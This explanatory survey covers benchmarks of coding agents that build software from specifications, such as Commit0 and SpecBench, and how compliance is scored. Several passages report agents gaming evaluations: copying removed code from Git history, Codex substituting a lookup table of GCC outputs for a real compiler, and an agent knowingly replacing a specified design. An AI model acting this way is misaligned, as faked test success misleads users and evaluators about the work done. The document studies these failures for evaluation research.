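# Building software and replicating research from a written specification: how often AI agents miss or replace stated requirements

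## What a complete specification is and how compliance is scored

A coding agent is a language model working inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its context (the text the model can see at any moment). Researchers now ask such agents to produce an entire product from a specification, the written material that defines what to produce. The agent may have to write a software library from its documentation, write a program from a requirements document, or replicate a study from the published paper. These tasks require far more than fixing one bug in existing code, the more familiar test of coding agents. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent fixes a bug, the architecture, dependencies and build system already exist, and the agent only has to supply a local change.

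Building from a specification means meeting many requirements at once, each a checkable thing that the result must do or contain. A bug report may contain two or three requirements, while a library's documentation can contain hundreds. An agent can meet most of them and still deliver something that differs from the specification, either because it made a mistake or because it preferred its own choice.

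### What "complete" can mean

Software engineers defined completeness long before language models existed. Standard 830, from the engineering standards body IEEE (1998), lists what a software requirements specification should cover: what the software does, how it interacts with people and other systems, how fast it must be, attributes such as security and portability, and any constraints on the implementation. *The Software Requirements Specification document* gives the standard's full completeness criterion, under which a specification is complete only if it includes all significant requirements and defines the software's responses to "all realizable classes of input data in all realizable classes of situations". *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), which rephrases the standard's criteria as questions for a reviewer, adds that the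 document must cover all of its terms.

Nobody can fully check a real document against that criterion, because nobody can list every class of input in advance. Completeness is therefore a matter of degree. It also concerns only behaviour. IEEE advises writers to keep design and implementation details out of the specification, so a complete document can still leave the agent free to choose its algorithms and file layout.

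The materials that agents receive in these benchmarks differ considerably in completeness. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used the user guides and reference pages of existing Python libraries. This documentation is broad, but its writers assumed that readers would already have the working library and could try out whatever the text left vague.

A requirements document written for the purpose can cover features more evenly. The one in Zero2Repo describes how each feature behaves in normal operation, at its limits and when something goes wrong. An accompanying interface contract fixes the names, arguments, return types and error types that the tests use. Without this contract, a test that calls a function named "parse" would fail on correct code in which the agent had named the function "read".

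A working program is a complete specification in the strictest sense, because anyone can run it on any input and see the output. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its usage documentation, and calls the program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". The program contains all the behaviour to be reproduced, but an agent can observe that behaviour only on the inputs it tries. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) avoided this limit by giving agents readable source code as the specification, so even the bugs in the original counted as behaviour to reproduce.

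A research paper is usually an incomplete specification, because it reports what its authors did and found but rarely records every setting that someone else would need to do the same. To address this, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) attaches an addendum to each paper with clarifications from its original authors.

Some benchmarks deliberately give the agent an incomplete specification. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), one task asks for a file parser without listing all the formats or edge cases, and the agent can ask a simulated user a limited number of questions. The final tests include malformed inputs that the opening document never mentions. An agent that fails them may have asked too few questions, which is a different weakness from disregarding a written requirement.

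### Four outcomes in one small example

Suppose an agent has to write a parser for configuration files from a specification with ten rules. Rule 6 requires the parser to stop with an error if a key appears twice. The specification does not mention empty files. Here are four runs.

- **Empty file.** The agent implements all ten rules, and it makes the parser return an empty table when the file is empty. This is gap-filling: the agent makes a choice on which the specification is silent. It violates nothing, even if the customer would have liked an error better.
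- **Forgotten rule.** The agent loses sight of rule 6, and its parser keeps the second value of a repeated key. Rule 6 is now a missed requirement, meaning a stated requirement that the delivered work does not meet, whatever the reason.
- **Overridden rule.** The agent reads rule 6, decides that an error would annoy users, and keeps the second value on purpose. This is improvisation: the agent puts its own choice in place of one that the specification states.
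- **No submission.** The agent writes good code for all ten rules and runs out of time before it submits anything.

The overridden rule is also a missed requirement, and the agent that overrode it could have written exactly the same code as the agent that forgot it, with only the history differing. The difference between gap-filling and improvisation depends on the text of the specification, so it is less clear when that text is vague. If rule 6 had been "handle repeated keys sensibly", keeping the second value would have been gap-filling rather than improvisation.

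### Three ways of scoring

Most of these benchmarks score the result with tests, short programs that use the delivered product and check whether it does what it should. Runnable tests are those the agent can run while it works, whether or not it can read their code. Hidden tests run only after the agent has submitted its work, because an agent with runnable tests can keep editing until they pass, and some edits will improve only the test results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds, and its hidden tests are designed to add no requirement beyond those in the specification and the runnable tests. Benchmark builders usually also keep a reference implementation, an existing solution known to pass the tests, which shows that the task can be done.

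There are two common ways to score test results. The pass rate is the share of tests that the delivered work passes. All-or-nothing scoring counts a task as solved only if every test passes. A human or a model can also grade the work against a rubric, with or without tests. A rubric is a list or tree of requirements, often weighted by importance.

The parser example shows how far these can differ. Suppose one of 50 hidden tests contains a repeated key, and the rubric gives rule 6 a weight of 3 and the other nine rules a weight of 1 each.

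| Run | Pass rate | All-or-nothing | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty file (gap-filling) | 100% | solved | 100% |
| Forgotten rule | 98% | not solved | 75% |
| Overridden rule | 98% | not solved | 75% |
| No submission | 0% | not solved | 0% |

The parser scores 98% because a pass rate counts tests, and only one of the 50 tests happens to cover rule 6. If the test writer had used ten of the 50 tests for repeated keys, the same parser would score 80%. All-or-nothing scoring avoids this problem, but it gives the same zero to a parser with one wrong rule and to a run that delivered nothing.

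A checklist can also be scored with or without partial credit. *OctoBench* (2026), which measures how well coding agents follow instructions, scores its checklist both ways, reporting the share of tasks in which the agent met every applicable item and the average share of items met.

A grader using a rubric can check requirements that are awkward to test, such as whether the code has the structure that the specification asks for, but the grader may be unreliable. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, compared GPT-4o as a judge with rule-based checking programs on short writing tasks. When each task had five instructions, 57% of answers followed all five according to the programs, and 82% according to GPT-4o. Even a plausible rubric score may not measure compliance. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes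 scoring code changes without running any tests. Across 15 systems, ranking them by the rubric scores of their failed changes agreed with ranking them by test results, but the paper marks as "not established" the claim that the score measures how well the code satisfies the requirements.

### Why a high pass rate can go with few solved tasks

Suppose that a specification has *n* requirements, that there is one test for each, and that the agent meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected pass rate is then *p*, however long the specification is. The probability of meeting all of them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

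P(all requirements met) = pⁿ

If *p* is 99%, an agent meets all of 10 requirements about 90% of the time, all of 100 about 37% of the time, and all of 500 less than 1% of the time. Improving from 99% to 99.9% on each requirement would barely change the pass rate, but on a specification with 100 requirements it would raise the share of solved tasks from 37% to 90%.

Yang and colleagues found that in Zero2Repo, which uses all-or-nothing scoring, 95 of the 121 submissions that failed after full judging had passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that on smaller coding tasks with added instructions, most advanced models followed every instruction less than half the time when there were three or more.

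The formula is only an illustration and would be a poor model of any actual benchmark, partly because *p* changes as *n* grows. Harada and colleagues tried predicting joint success by multiplying the success rates of single instructions. When they measured each rate with that instruction alone, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured the rates with all ten instructions present, the error fell to 2 points. In their programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five other rules. These are models from 2024, and newer ones presumably cope better, but an agent's reliability on one isolated requirement is still a bad guide to its reliability on that requirement inside a long document.

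The other problem is that misses cluster. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found the failures nearly independent, and traced most of what dependence there was to shared features of the text, since a wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that involves the sentence count. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. At least part of that difference comes from averaging over unequal models. The strongest met about 80% of constraints overall, and 80% to the eighth power is 17%.)

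One mistake can spread in many more ways in software than in a short essay. In one Commit0 experiment, an agent left a single file of the portalocker library unfinished, so the library had no "lock" function. The test program could not load the library, and every test failed. The pass rate would have been zero even if the rest of the library had been perfect.

The share of solved tasks can depend heavily on how failures cluster across runs. Suppose a task has 100 requirements and runs meet 99% of them on average. If one run in every hundred misses all 100 requirements and the others miss none, 99% of runs solve the task. If every run misses exactly one requirement, no run solves it.

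### What a test score cannot show

A requirement that no test covers has no effect on a test score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this for ProgramBench, where no finite set of tests checks all of the original program's behaviour. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the task description required a reusable library of components. Several runs did not meet this requirement because they put important behaviour in a demonstration page and left the corresponding library code unused or missing. They still passed all 222 tests, because the tests exercised the page.

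Tests can also be wrong about the requirements they do cover. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which asks agents to write checks from a specification, counts a check as faithful only if it rejects an implementation that violates the specification and accepts every one that satisfies it, including valid alternatives to the original. In the parser example, a test that requires an error for an empty file would fail this standard, because it would record a failure where the agent had only filled a gap. A reference implementation does not prevent this problem, because whoever wrote it had to fill the same gaps, and tests derived from it can easily treat those choices as requirements.

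A failed test does not show why the agent failed. The agent may never have read rule 6, may have misread it (perhaps as a rule about adjacent keys only), may have been unable to implement it, or may have understood it and set it aside. The test report is the same in all four cases, and telling them apart requires at least a record of what the agent wrote as it worked. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a task that an agent failed by two tests out of 69. The agent's written reasoning shows that it had considered a design that met the requirement, switched to another, and judged the replacement "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" ("preserving" was the specification's word). From the score alone, the failure looks like a small oversight.

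## Commit0: rebuilding Python libraries from their documentation and tests

Commit0, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2024, gives an agent far more help than most later benchmarks do. The agent receives a Python library's documentation, a skeleton of its code, and all the tests that will determine the agent's score. The name refers to starting a library before its first commit, or saved version, in the version-control system Git.

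### How a library becomes a task

The benchmark contains 54 existing Python libraries, packages of code that other programs can call. Zhao and colleagues looked for libraries with documentation detailed enough to serve as a specification and enough tests to check a new implementation. Many software projects have neither, so results on Commit0 probably overstate how well agents would do on an average project.

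Zhao and colleagues kept each library's files but removed the code inside its public functions, the ones users call, leaving only their names and arguments. They deleted private functions, which are internal helpers, entirely. For example, a library might have a public function that turns a title into a web address and a private one that strips accents from letters. The agent sees the public function with an empty body and no sign of the helper. It can write a similar helper, a different one or none. If the documentation doesn't mention the helper either, any of these choices is gap-filling.

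Zhao and colleagues also crawled each library's documentation website and saved the pages as a PDF. These PDFs run from about 10,000 to 300,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), or very roughly 7,500 to 225,000 English words. The library's own unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of the program, stay in place. The agent can read and run them as often as it likes, and the same tests determine its final score.

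A smaller "lite" split contains 16 libraries with fewer functions to write. The libraries include tinydb (a small database), jinja (which fills in text templates), chardet (which guesses a file's character encoding) and minitorch (a teaching version of the machine-learning library PyTorch). Most later studies use only this split.

### Drafting and then repairing

Zhao and colleagues built an agent called SDE-I, which works in three stages:

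1. It drafts the missing functions file by file, in dependency order. If one file uses code from another, the agent writes the other file first, so that the model can see the code it will be calling.
2. It runs static analysis, meaning tools that inspect code without executing it, and asks the model to fix the errors they report. Such tools can catch a misspelt variable name or a piece of text passed where a number belongs.
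3. It runs the unit tests, gives the model the error messages from the failures, and lets it edit the code.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, SDE-I had an average pass rate on lite of 17.8% after the draft, 18.8% after static analysis and 29.3% after the test stage. Static analysis probably added so little because it doesn't run the code and has no information about what a function is for, so it can't detect that the function returns the wrong answer. A failing test usually shows both the expected value and the one the code returned.

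The averages conceal very different outcomes for individual libraries. Here are the numbers of tests passed for deprecated, a library that lets programmers mark functions as out of date, and cookiecutter, which creates new projects from templates:

| Library | After the draft | After static analysis | After test feedback | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deprecated | 73 | 80 | 151 | 171 |
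| cookiecutter | 108 | 102 | 16 | 367 |

Test feedback nearly doubled the score on `deprecated`, but on `cookiecutter` it cut the share of tests passed from 29% for the agent's first draft to 4%. The agent probably broke 86 tests through one or a few bad edits to code that most of the tests use, rather than through separate mistakes. The final score therefore partly measures whether an agent notices that its repairs have made things worse, which has little to do with whether it understood the documentation.

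The test stage's apparent effect on these two libraries depends on how their results are averaged. The mean of the two pass rates rises from 36% after the draft to 46% at the end, but the pass rate across all 538 tests falls from 34% to 31%. The results differ because cookiecutter has more than twice as many tests as deprecated and so counts for more in the pooled rate.

Zhao and colleagues also tried OpenHands, a general-purpose harness in which the model decides what to read, write and run. It scored 42.95% on lite and 15.25% on all 54 libraries. If both figures are plain averages over libraries, the 38 libraries outside lite averaged about 3.6%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that no agent of the time could fully reproduce the libraries.

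### What the documentation contributed

Since Commit0 supplies documentation, a skeleton and tests together, a pass rate alone does not show how much the documentation helped, so Zhao and colleagues varied the documentation. Adding the first 10,000 tokens of the documentation PDF lowered the pass rate. Searching the PDF for relevant passages and adding 10,000 tokens of those worked better than adding the first 10,000.

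Irrelevant text is the likely explanation. A manual often opens with installation instructions and an introductory tour, and the rule for a particular function may come 100,000 tokens later. The first 10,000 tokens cover all of the shortest document but only about 3% of the longest. The comparison with retrieval supports this explanation, because both versions added the same amount of text and differed only in which passages they included.

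The agent could already get much of the documentation's information from the function names and the tests, so its score could stay level or drop even if the documentation was accurate and the model had understood it. The result therefore does not establish that documentation is useless to agents or that they disregard its requirements. The experiment also used models from 2024, and newer ones may well cope better with long and partly irrelevant documents.

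The experiment also did not separate kinds of content, such as reference pages and worked examples. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), which studies five Python libraries, similarly criticizes Commit0 for treating the document as a fixed input and not examining how different types of instruction affect the result.

A later experiment on 29 of the Commit0 libraries comes closer to showing how an agent uses a fuller specification. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) replaced the original documentation and the skeleton with documents a language model wrote from a map of each library's code. In one condition, the agent received a short statement of the library's purpose. In the other, it also received a list of requirements and a description of the architecture, which made the task text almost five times as long. Both conditions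 included a contract naming the modules (code files), classes and functions that the tests import. The agent could run 30% of the tests, and the other 70% were hidden until grading.

The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests with the short statement and 35.8% with all the documents, a difference that could easily be chance. But the longer documents did bring the agent's modules closer to those in the original library. Sas and colleagues compared the two sets, leaving out modules that the contract had already named. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when the sets match exactly and falls when the agent omits modules or adds others. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with the longer documents. The agent also built 70% of the modules named in those documents when it had them, compared with 58% when it did not.

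So the agent used the architecture description, but its test pass rate hardly changed. A customer who had asked for that structure would have received code closer to the request.

Two limitations make the flat test result less conclusive. The documents were of mixed quality, and a language model rated their correctness as only middling. Also, 69% of runs used all 1,000 steps, so many agents may have run out of steps before better documents could help.

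### Tests as a second specification

An agent can learn a requirement from a test without opening the documentation. Suppose the documentation for the deprecated library says that a warning must include the programmer's reason for retiring a function. If a test calls a retired function and checks that the warning contains the words "use the new version", the agent can work out the rule from the test. If the documentation also says that the warning must point to the line of code that made the call, but no test checks this, missing the rule doesn't lower the agent's score. The same is true of any untested requirement.

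A high pass rate on Commit0 is therefore only weak evidence that an agent followed the documentation. The tests act as a second specification, and only they affect the score. If the documentation and the tests disagree, an agent maximises its score by following the tests. The tests do help when they require a particular choice that the documentation doesn't mention, because the agent can look it up there.

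Some indirect evidence suggests that working out what to build is not the hard part of Commit0. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied the stage of work at which a lead agent could use a team of helpers. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to discover a program's behaviour by running it, helpers gave the best value during planning. On Commit0's lite split, helpers who wrote code were the most effective in eight of ten settings. Samway and colleagues attribute this to the skeleton, which already serves as a plan, and to the supplied tests, which leave little to discover. The result rests on 16 libraries and one run per configuration, so they treat it as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

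An agent working on Commit0 can run the tests it will be scored on, so it also does not have to judge for itself whether its program is complete. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) chose not to use Commit0 for this reason and used benchmarks that withhold the tests, as Zero2Repo does.

In the experiment by Sas and colleagues, the agent passed about half of the tests it could run and about a third of the hidden ones. Fitting the code to the visible tests may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of tests may have differed in difficulty. SpecBench was built to study gaps of this kind. An ordinary Commit0 score corresponds to the higher figure, because in Commit0 the agent can run every test.

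Some low scores on Commit0 come from unfinished work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes three runs on minitorch where the cause is fairly clear. Most of the library depends on a file called autodiff.py. In one run, a manager agent divided the work among several others but never assigned that file, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. A single agent started the file but didn't finish it, and passed 17.4%. In another team run, the manager assigned the file, and the team passed 34.3%.

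On this account, the agents in both weaker runs left a central piece of the library missing or half-written, which caused tests elsewhere to fail. Neither run involved improvisation. Someone could check every Commit0 run for unfinished work by searching the submitted code for functions that are still empty, but deliberate departures from the documentation would be harder to find.

Giving an agent more iterations does not reliably fix incomplete work. Geng and Neubig doubled a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 iterations and found little improvement on Commit0's lite split. One of their three models did slightly worse with the higher limit.

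### Remembered code and copied code

All 54 libraries were public long before the benchmark existed, so a model may have been trained on the original code. If the model learned how jinja works in training, an agent using it can rebuild much of the library without reading the documentation.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models were reciting the libraries from memory by measuring 10-gram overlap, the share of runs of ten consecutive tokens that appear in both the generated code and the original. A function recited from memory would match the original in nearly all of its 10-grams, while one written afresh would match in few beyond stock phrases that any programmer would use. They found little overlap, which was reasonable evidence that the models of 2024 were not reciting the libraries word for word.

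The check is much less reassuring for later models. It covered particular outputs from particular models, and newer models have had further training on public code. It also detects only literal copying, and renaming one variable breaks every 10-gram that contains it. A model could even remember what a library does, including its odd cases, and write entirely new code that does the same. The overlap would be low even though the behaviour came from memory and not from the specification. Samway and colleagues suspect that training on these public libraries is the main reason frontier models now do so well on the lite split.

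Some agents did not need to remember the original code because it was in their workspace. In early 2026 OpenHands, the organisation behind the harness, launched the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that uses Commit0 to test building software from scratch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then examined the agents' actions with a tool that groups similar behaviour, and noticed an unusual cluster of commands that read the project's history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) explains that the setup had removed the code from the current version of each library but left the full Git history, so an agent could look up the earlier version and copy the answer.

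OpenHands closed the gap by giving agents a copy without the history, and ran the models again:

| Model | Score with history | Score without | Average time with history | Average time without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
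| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the Index uses the lite split with all-or-nothing scoring. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight libraries to solving three, while taking almost four times as long. These changes are hard to explain except by copying, and Neubig says this model was especially effective at using the shortcut.

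The evidence for the other four is weaker. Each lost only about two libraries, and two runs of the same agent can differ by that much by chance. DeepSeek's model also finished faster after the fix, which would be surprising if it had been copying before.

An agent that retrieves the original library can pass every test without reading any of the documentation's requirements, because the library meets them about as well as any code could. Copying is thus an extreme case in which the score doesn't measure how the agent handled its specification. A fresh 10-gram check would have caught the copying, but it could not have shown whether the code came from the history or from the agent's memory. Scores from before the fix may include more such copying.

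### Scores since 2024

Commit0 scores are hard to compare across studies because researchers have changed the harness and the scoring as well as the model. The OpenHands Index apparently reports the share of libraries solved, while most papers report an average pass rate, which can be much higher. Geng and Neubig, who used OpenHands, report an average pass rate of 42.3% for a single agent running MiniMax 2.5. The same model solved 18.8% of the libraries in the corrected Index.

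*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 88.2% when averaged across libraries, but the same runs passed 76.2% of all tests pooled together. The 88.2% figure also uses the better of two attempts at each library, one by a single agent and one by a team, so it is higher than what a user would get from either attempt alone.

These are the main results on the lite split:

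| Date | Source | Model and harness | Result on lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SDE-I | 29.3% average pass rate |
| December 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | OpenHands | 42.95% average pass rate |
| February 2026 | Neubig | GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenHands | 50% of libraries solved, after the fix |
| March 2026 | Geng and Neubig | Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 53.1% average pass rate alone, 59.1% as a team |
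| May 2026 | *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* | Best of three models, OpenHands | 88.2% average pass rate, better of two attempts |
| October 2026 | Samway and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, their own minimal harness | 12 of 16 libraries solved |

When the Index launched, GPT-5.2-Codex worked about twice as long on Commit0 as Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded considerably more often, though this was before the fix. A few months later, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models were leading on this kind of work.

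The results that count solved libraries are probably the most informative to compare. GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of the 16 libraries in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 in October. The harness changed along with the model, so some of the gain may not come from the model. Still, agents could not rebuild whole libraries in 2024.

Samway and colleagues describe lite as close to saturation, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. They moved their Commit0 results to an appendix and ran their main experiments on ProgramBench, where a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored between 52% and 58% depending on its instructions. The recent scores in the table also exclude the 38 libraries outside lite, where OpenHands passed very few tests in 2024.

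## SpecBench: runnable tests of single features and hidden tests of their combinations

In Commit0, agents can run every test that counts towards their score, so code can score highly even if it works on little beyond those tests. SpecBench, released in May 2026 by Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI, hides most of its tests from the agent. The agent can run tests of individual features, and the hidden tests check whether the same features work together.

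Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the runnable tests and call the difference the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work it is meant to measure, as when a pupil memorises the answers to a practice exam. The name is disputed because an unfinished program also produces a gap, even when the agent made no attempt to game the tests.

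### Thirty systems to build from scratch

The benchmark has 30 tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference implementation has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, whose reference implementation has about 110,000. Other tasks include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a C compiler. For each task the agent receives a specification, starter code with empty functions, and the runnable tests.

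In one task, the agent has to build a database that supports SQL, the standard language for querying databases. SELECT picks out columns, JOIN matches the rows of two tables, and GROUP BY collects rows that share a value. The runnable tests check each of these alone. A hidden test might use a single query to join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only the larger groups.

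According to the specification, people will use the finished system in ways that combine its features. Zhao and colleagues intended the hidden tests to add no requirements beyond the specification. If they succeeded, every failed hidden test means the agent missed a requirement, and no agent fails a test because of how it filled a gap in the specification.

Other benchmarks have often included tests that depend on details the agent had no way to know. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited one benchmark with 98 graded milestones and found that 25 had a test that required a name or file path the agent could neither read nor infer. The problem was common where the specification was release notes or a model-written summary. It was almost absent where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests, which is encouraging for SpecBench.

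The concern is with the C compiler task, where 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The task's runnable tests cover features like arithmetic, pointers and loops. Rejecting invalid programs isn't a combination of those features, so the 61 tests are fair only if the specification asks for the rejections. Any C programmer would expect a compiler to reject such programs, but that expectation is a weaker standard than a written requirement.

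### How the gap works

The definition is a subtraction:

gap = runnable pass rate − hidden pass rate

In an example with invented numbers, an agent builds a calendar program that passes 39 of 40 runnable tests (97.5%) and 54 of 90 hidden tests (60%), so the gap is 37.5 percentage points. A second agent stops early, and its program passes 20 of 40 runnable tests (50%) and 36 of 90 hidden tests (40%), for a gap of 10 points. A third agent delivers a program that doesn't start, so it passes no tests and its gap is 0.

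The worst program has the smallest gap. This also happens in the real data, where Zhao and colleagues report gaps of 0 on the C compiler task for compilers that did not work at all. A run that produces nothing usable looks perfect on this measure, so the gap means little without the hidden pass rate.

A gap can also arise from ordinary bugs, even if the agent hasn't gamed the tests. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an agent has edited every feature until its runnable test passes, and that each feature also works in 95% of other situations. The runnable pass rate is 100%. If bugs occur independently, a hidden test that combines four features passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the gap is 19 points. With ten features per test, the gap would be 40 points.

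### What the runs showed

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three harnesses: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode running several models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They ran each agent inside a search strategy, a program that repeatedly prompts the agent for a new version of the code and selects which version to develop further. Linear keeps refining a single version. Autoresearch does the same but returns the version with the highest pass rate on the runnable tests. AIDE explores several branches and extends the most promising.

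Every model could come close to a perfect score on the runnable tests. The hidden scores differed widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude guide to programming ability. Since the runnable scores were nearly equal, comparing the gaps is in effect comparing hidden pass rates, so the larger gaps mean that weaker models wrote programs that worked less well.

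Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Its scores on the runnable tests were near the maximum, so its programs must have passed only a little over half of the hidden tests. Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models in the study, so the trend across models leaves a lot of the variation in the gaps unexplained.

The gap also grew with task size, measured by the length of the reference implementation. Zhao and colleagues fitted the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. (The abstract gives 28 points and omits the percentile, so the figure is easy to mistake for the growth of a typical gap.) The fit is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points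 on tasks above 25,000.

Part of the growth may come from how thinly the runnable tests cover the larger programs. The last column here is the average code size divided by the average number of runnable tests:

| Size of reference implementation | Average lines | Average runnable tests | Average hidden tests | Lines per runnable test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 96 |
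| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 844 |

A large program has about as many runnable tests as a small one, so it has nearly nine times as much code per test. Zhao and colleagues note that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features. The trend might have been flatter if the number of tests had grown in proportion to the code, though nobody has tried this.

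More search did not reliably narrow the gap. As the search went on, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often widened. No strategy was best for every agent. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, while the choice made little difference for Claude Code.

An earlier version of the project, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found a stronger effect of search on a different kind of task. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the hidden measure was whether a whole model then trained faster. The gap between success on the visible and hidden measures widened from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. The speed task leaves room for improvement at every step, whereas SpecBench agents may get a nearly perfect score on the runnable tests early and have little left to improve.

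### A memorised compiler and a database in pieces

Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs with large gaps. The most striking was Codex's C compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can execute. Codex instead ran the test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored what each one printed in a table of 2,900 lines. Given a program, the fake compiler looks it up in the table and emits code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the runnable tests and none of the hidden ones.

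Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the runnable tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selects programs mechanically by their scores on the runnable tests, so it discarded the compiler when Codex cheated with the table and scored higher.

The SQL database shows a much more common failure, which Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation. Agents often wrote separate pieces of code for SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING (which filters groups). Each piece worked on its own, but they had no shared record of which columns existed at each point in a query. When a hidden test grouped rows by a column from a joined table, the grouping code couldn't find the column. One such database passed all the runnable tests but 35% of the hidden ones. The task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 percentage points, so gaps between its runnable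 and hidden scores are rough.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, with GCC's "torture suite" of over 900 test programs as the target. Neither the model nor its supervisors used SpecBench.

| Program | Runnable tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
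| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Almost all of the failures of Claude's C Compiler were on invalid programs, which it compiled without reporting an error. The torture suite could not have exposed this problem because it contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues took 150 of their hidden tests from that suite, which this compiler passes in full. If it also passed those 150 in their evaluation, the totals imply that it rejected only about a fifth of the 61 invalid programs.

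### Gaming or incomplete work

Zhao and colleagues write that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy" (the runnable tests). They argue that an agent that isn't gaming the tests could pass both sets, since the hidden tests add no requirements and a reference implementation passes them all. But the reference implementation shows only that the task is possible, not that a particular model could have done it in the time available, which was ten minutes per step (twenty for compilers). An agent that builds every feature honestly will still have a positive gap if it fails to make the features work together or runs out of steps before it tries.

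SpecBench's own case studies count against treating every gap as reward hacking. The paper says of the isolated database features that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking", and it found deliberate exploits to be rare. The real compiler that AIDE discarded has a gap of 10 points, so the formula counts it as partly a hack, although the paper describes it as genuine. Claude's C Compiler has a gap of 14.5 points on runnable tests that nobody had optimised it to pass. The paper counts this as reward hacking against the torture suite, but forgetting to handle invalid input when no test demands it is an ordinary programming mistake.

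The isolated database features are missed requirements, and nothing in the code suggests that the agent chose to miss them. The memorised compiler is an extreme form of improvisation, because the specification asked for a compiler and the agent substituted a table of another compiler's answers. Misunderstanding how compilers work would not lead an agent to do this, but the code alone doesn't show whether it saw the table as forbidden or as a fair way to raise the score.

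SpecBench's use of "reward hacking" is defensible if the term is taken broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, counts the neglect of any quality that the score does not measure as reward hacking. That description fits an agent that stops when the runnable tests pass, even though the specification promises that features will work together and the agent could have written a few combined queries of its own. If a customer sees only a report of passing tests, the report is equally misleading whatever the agent's motive. But most readers will take "hacking" to mean cheating, and the gap does not measure how often agents cheat.

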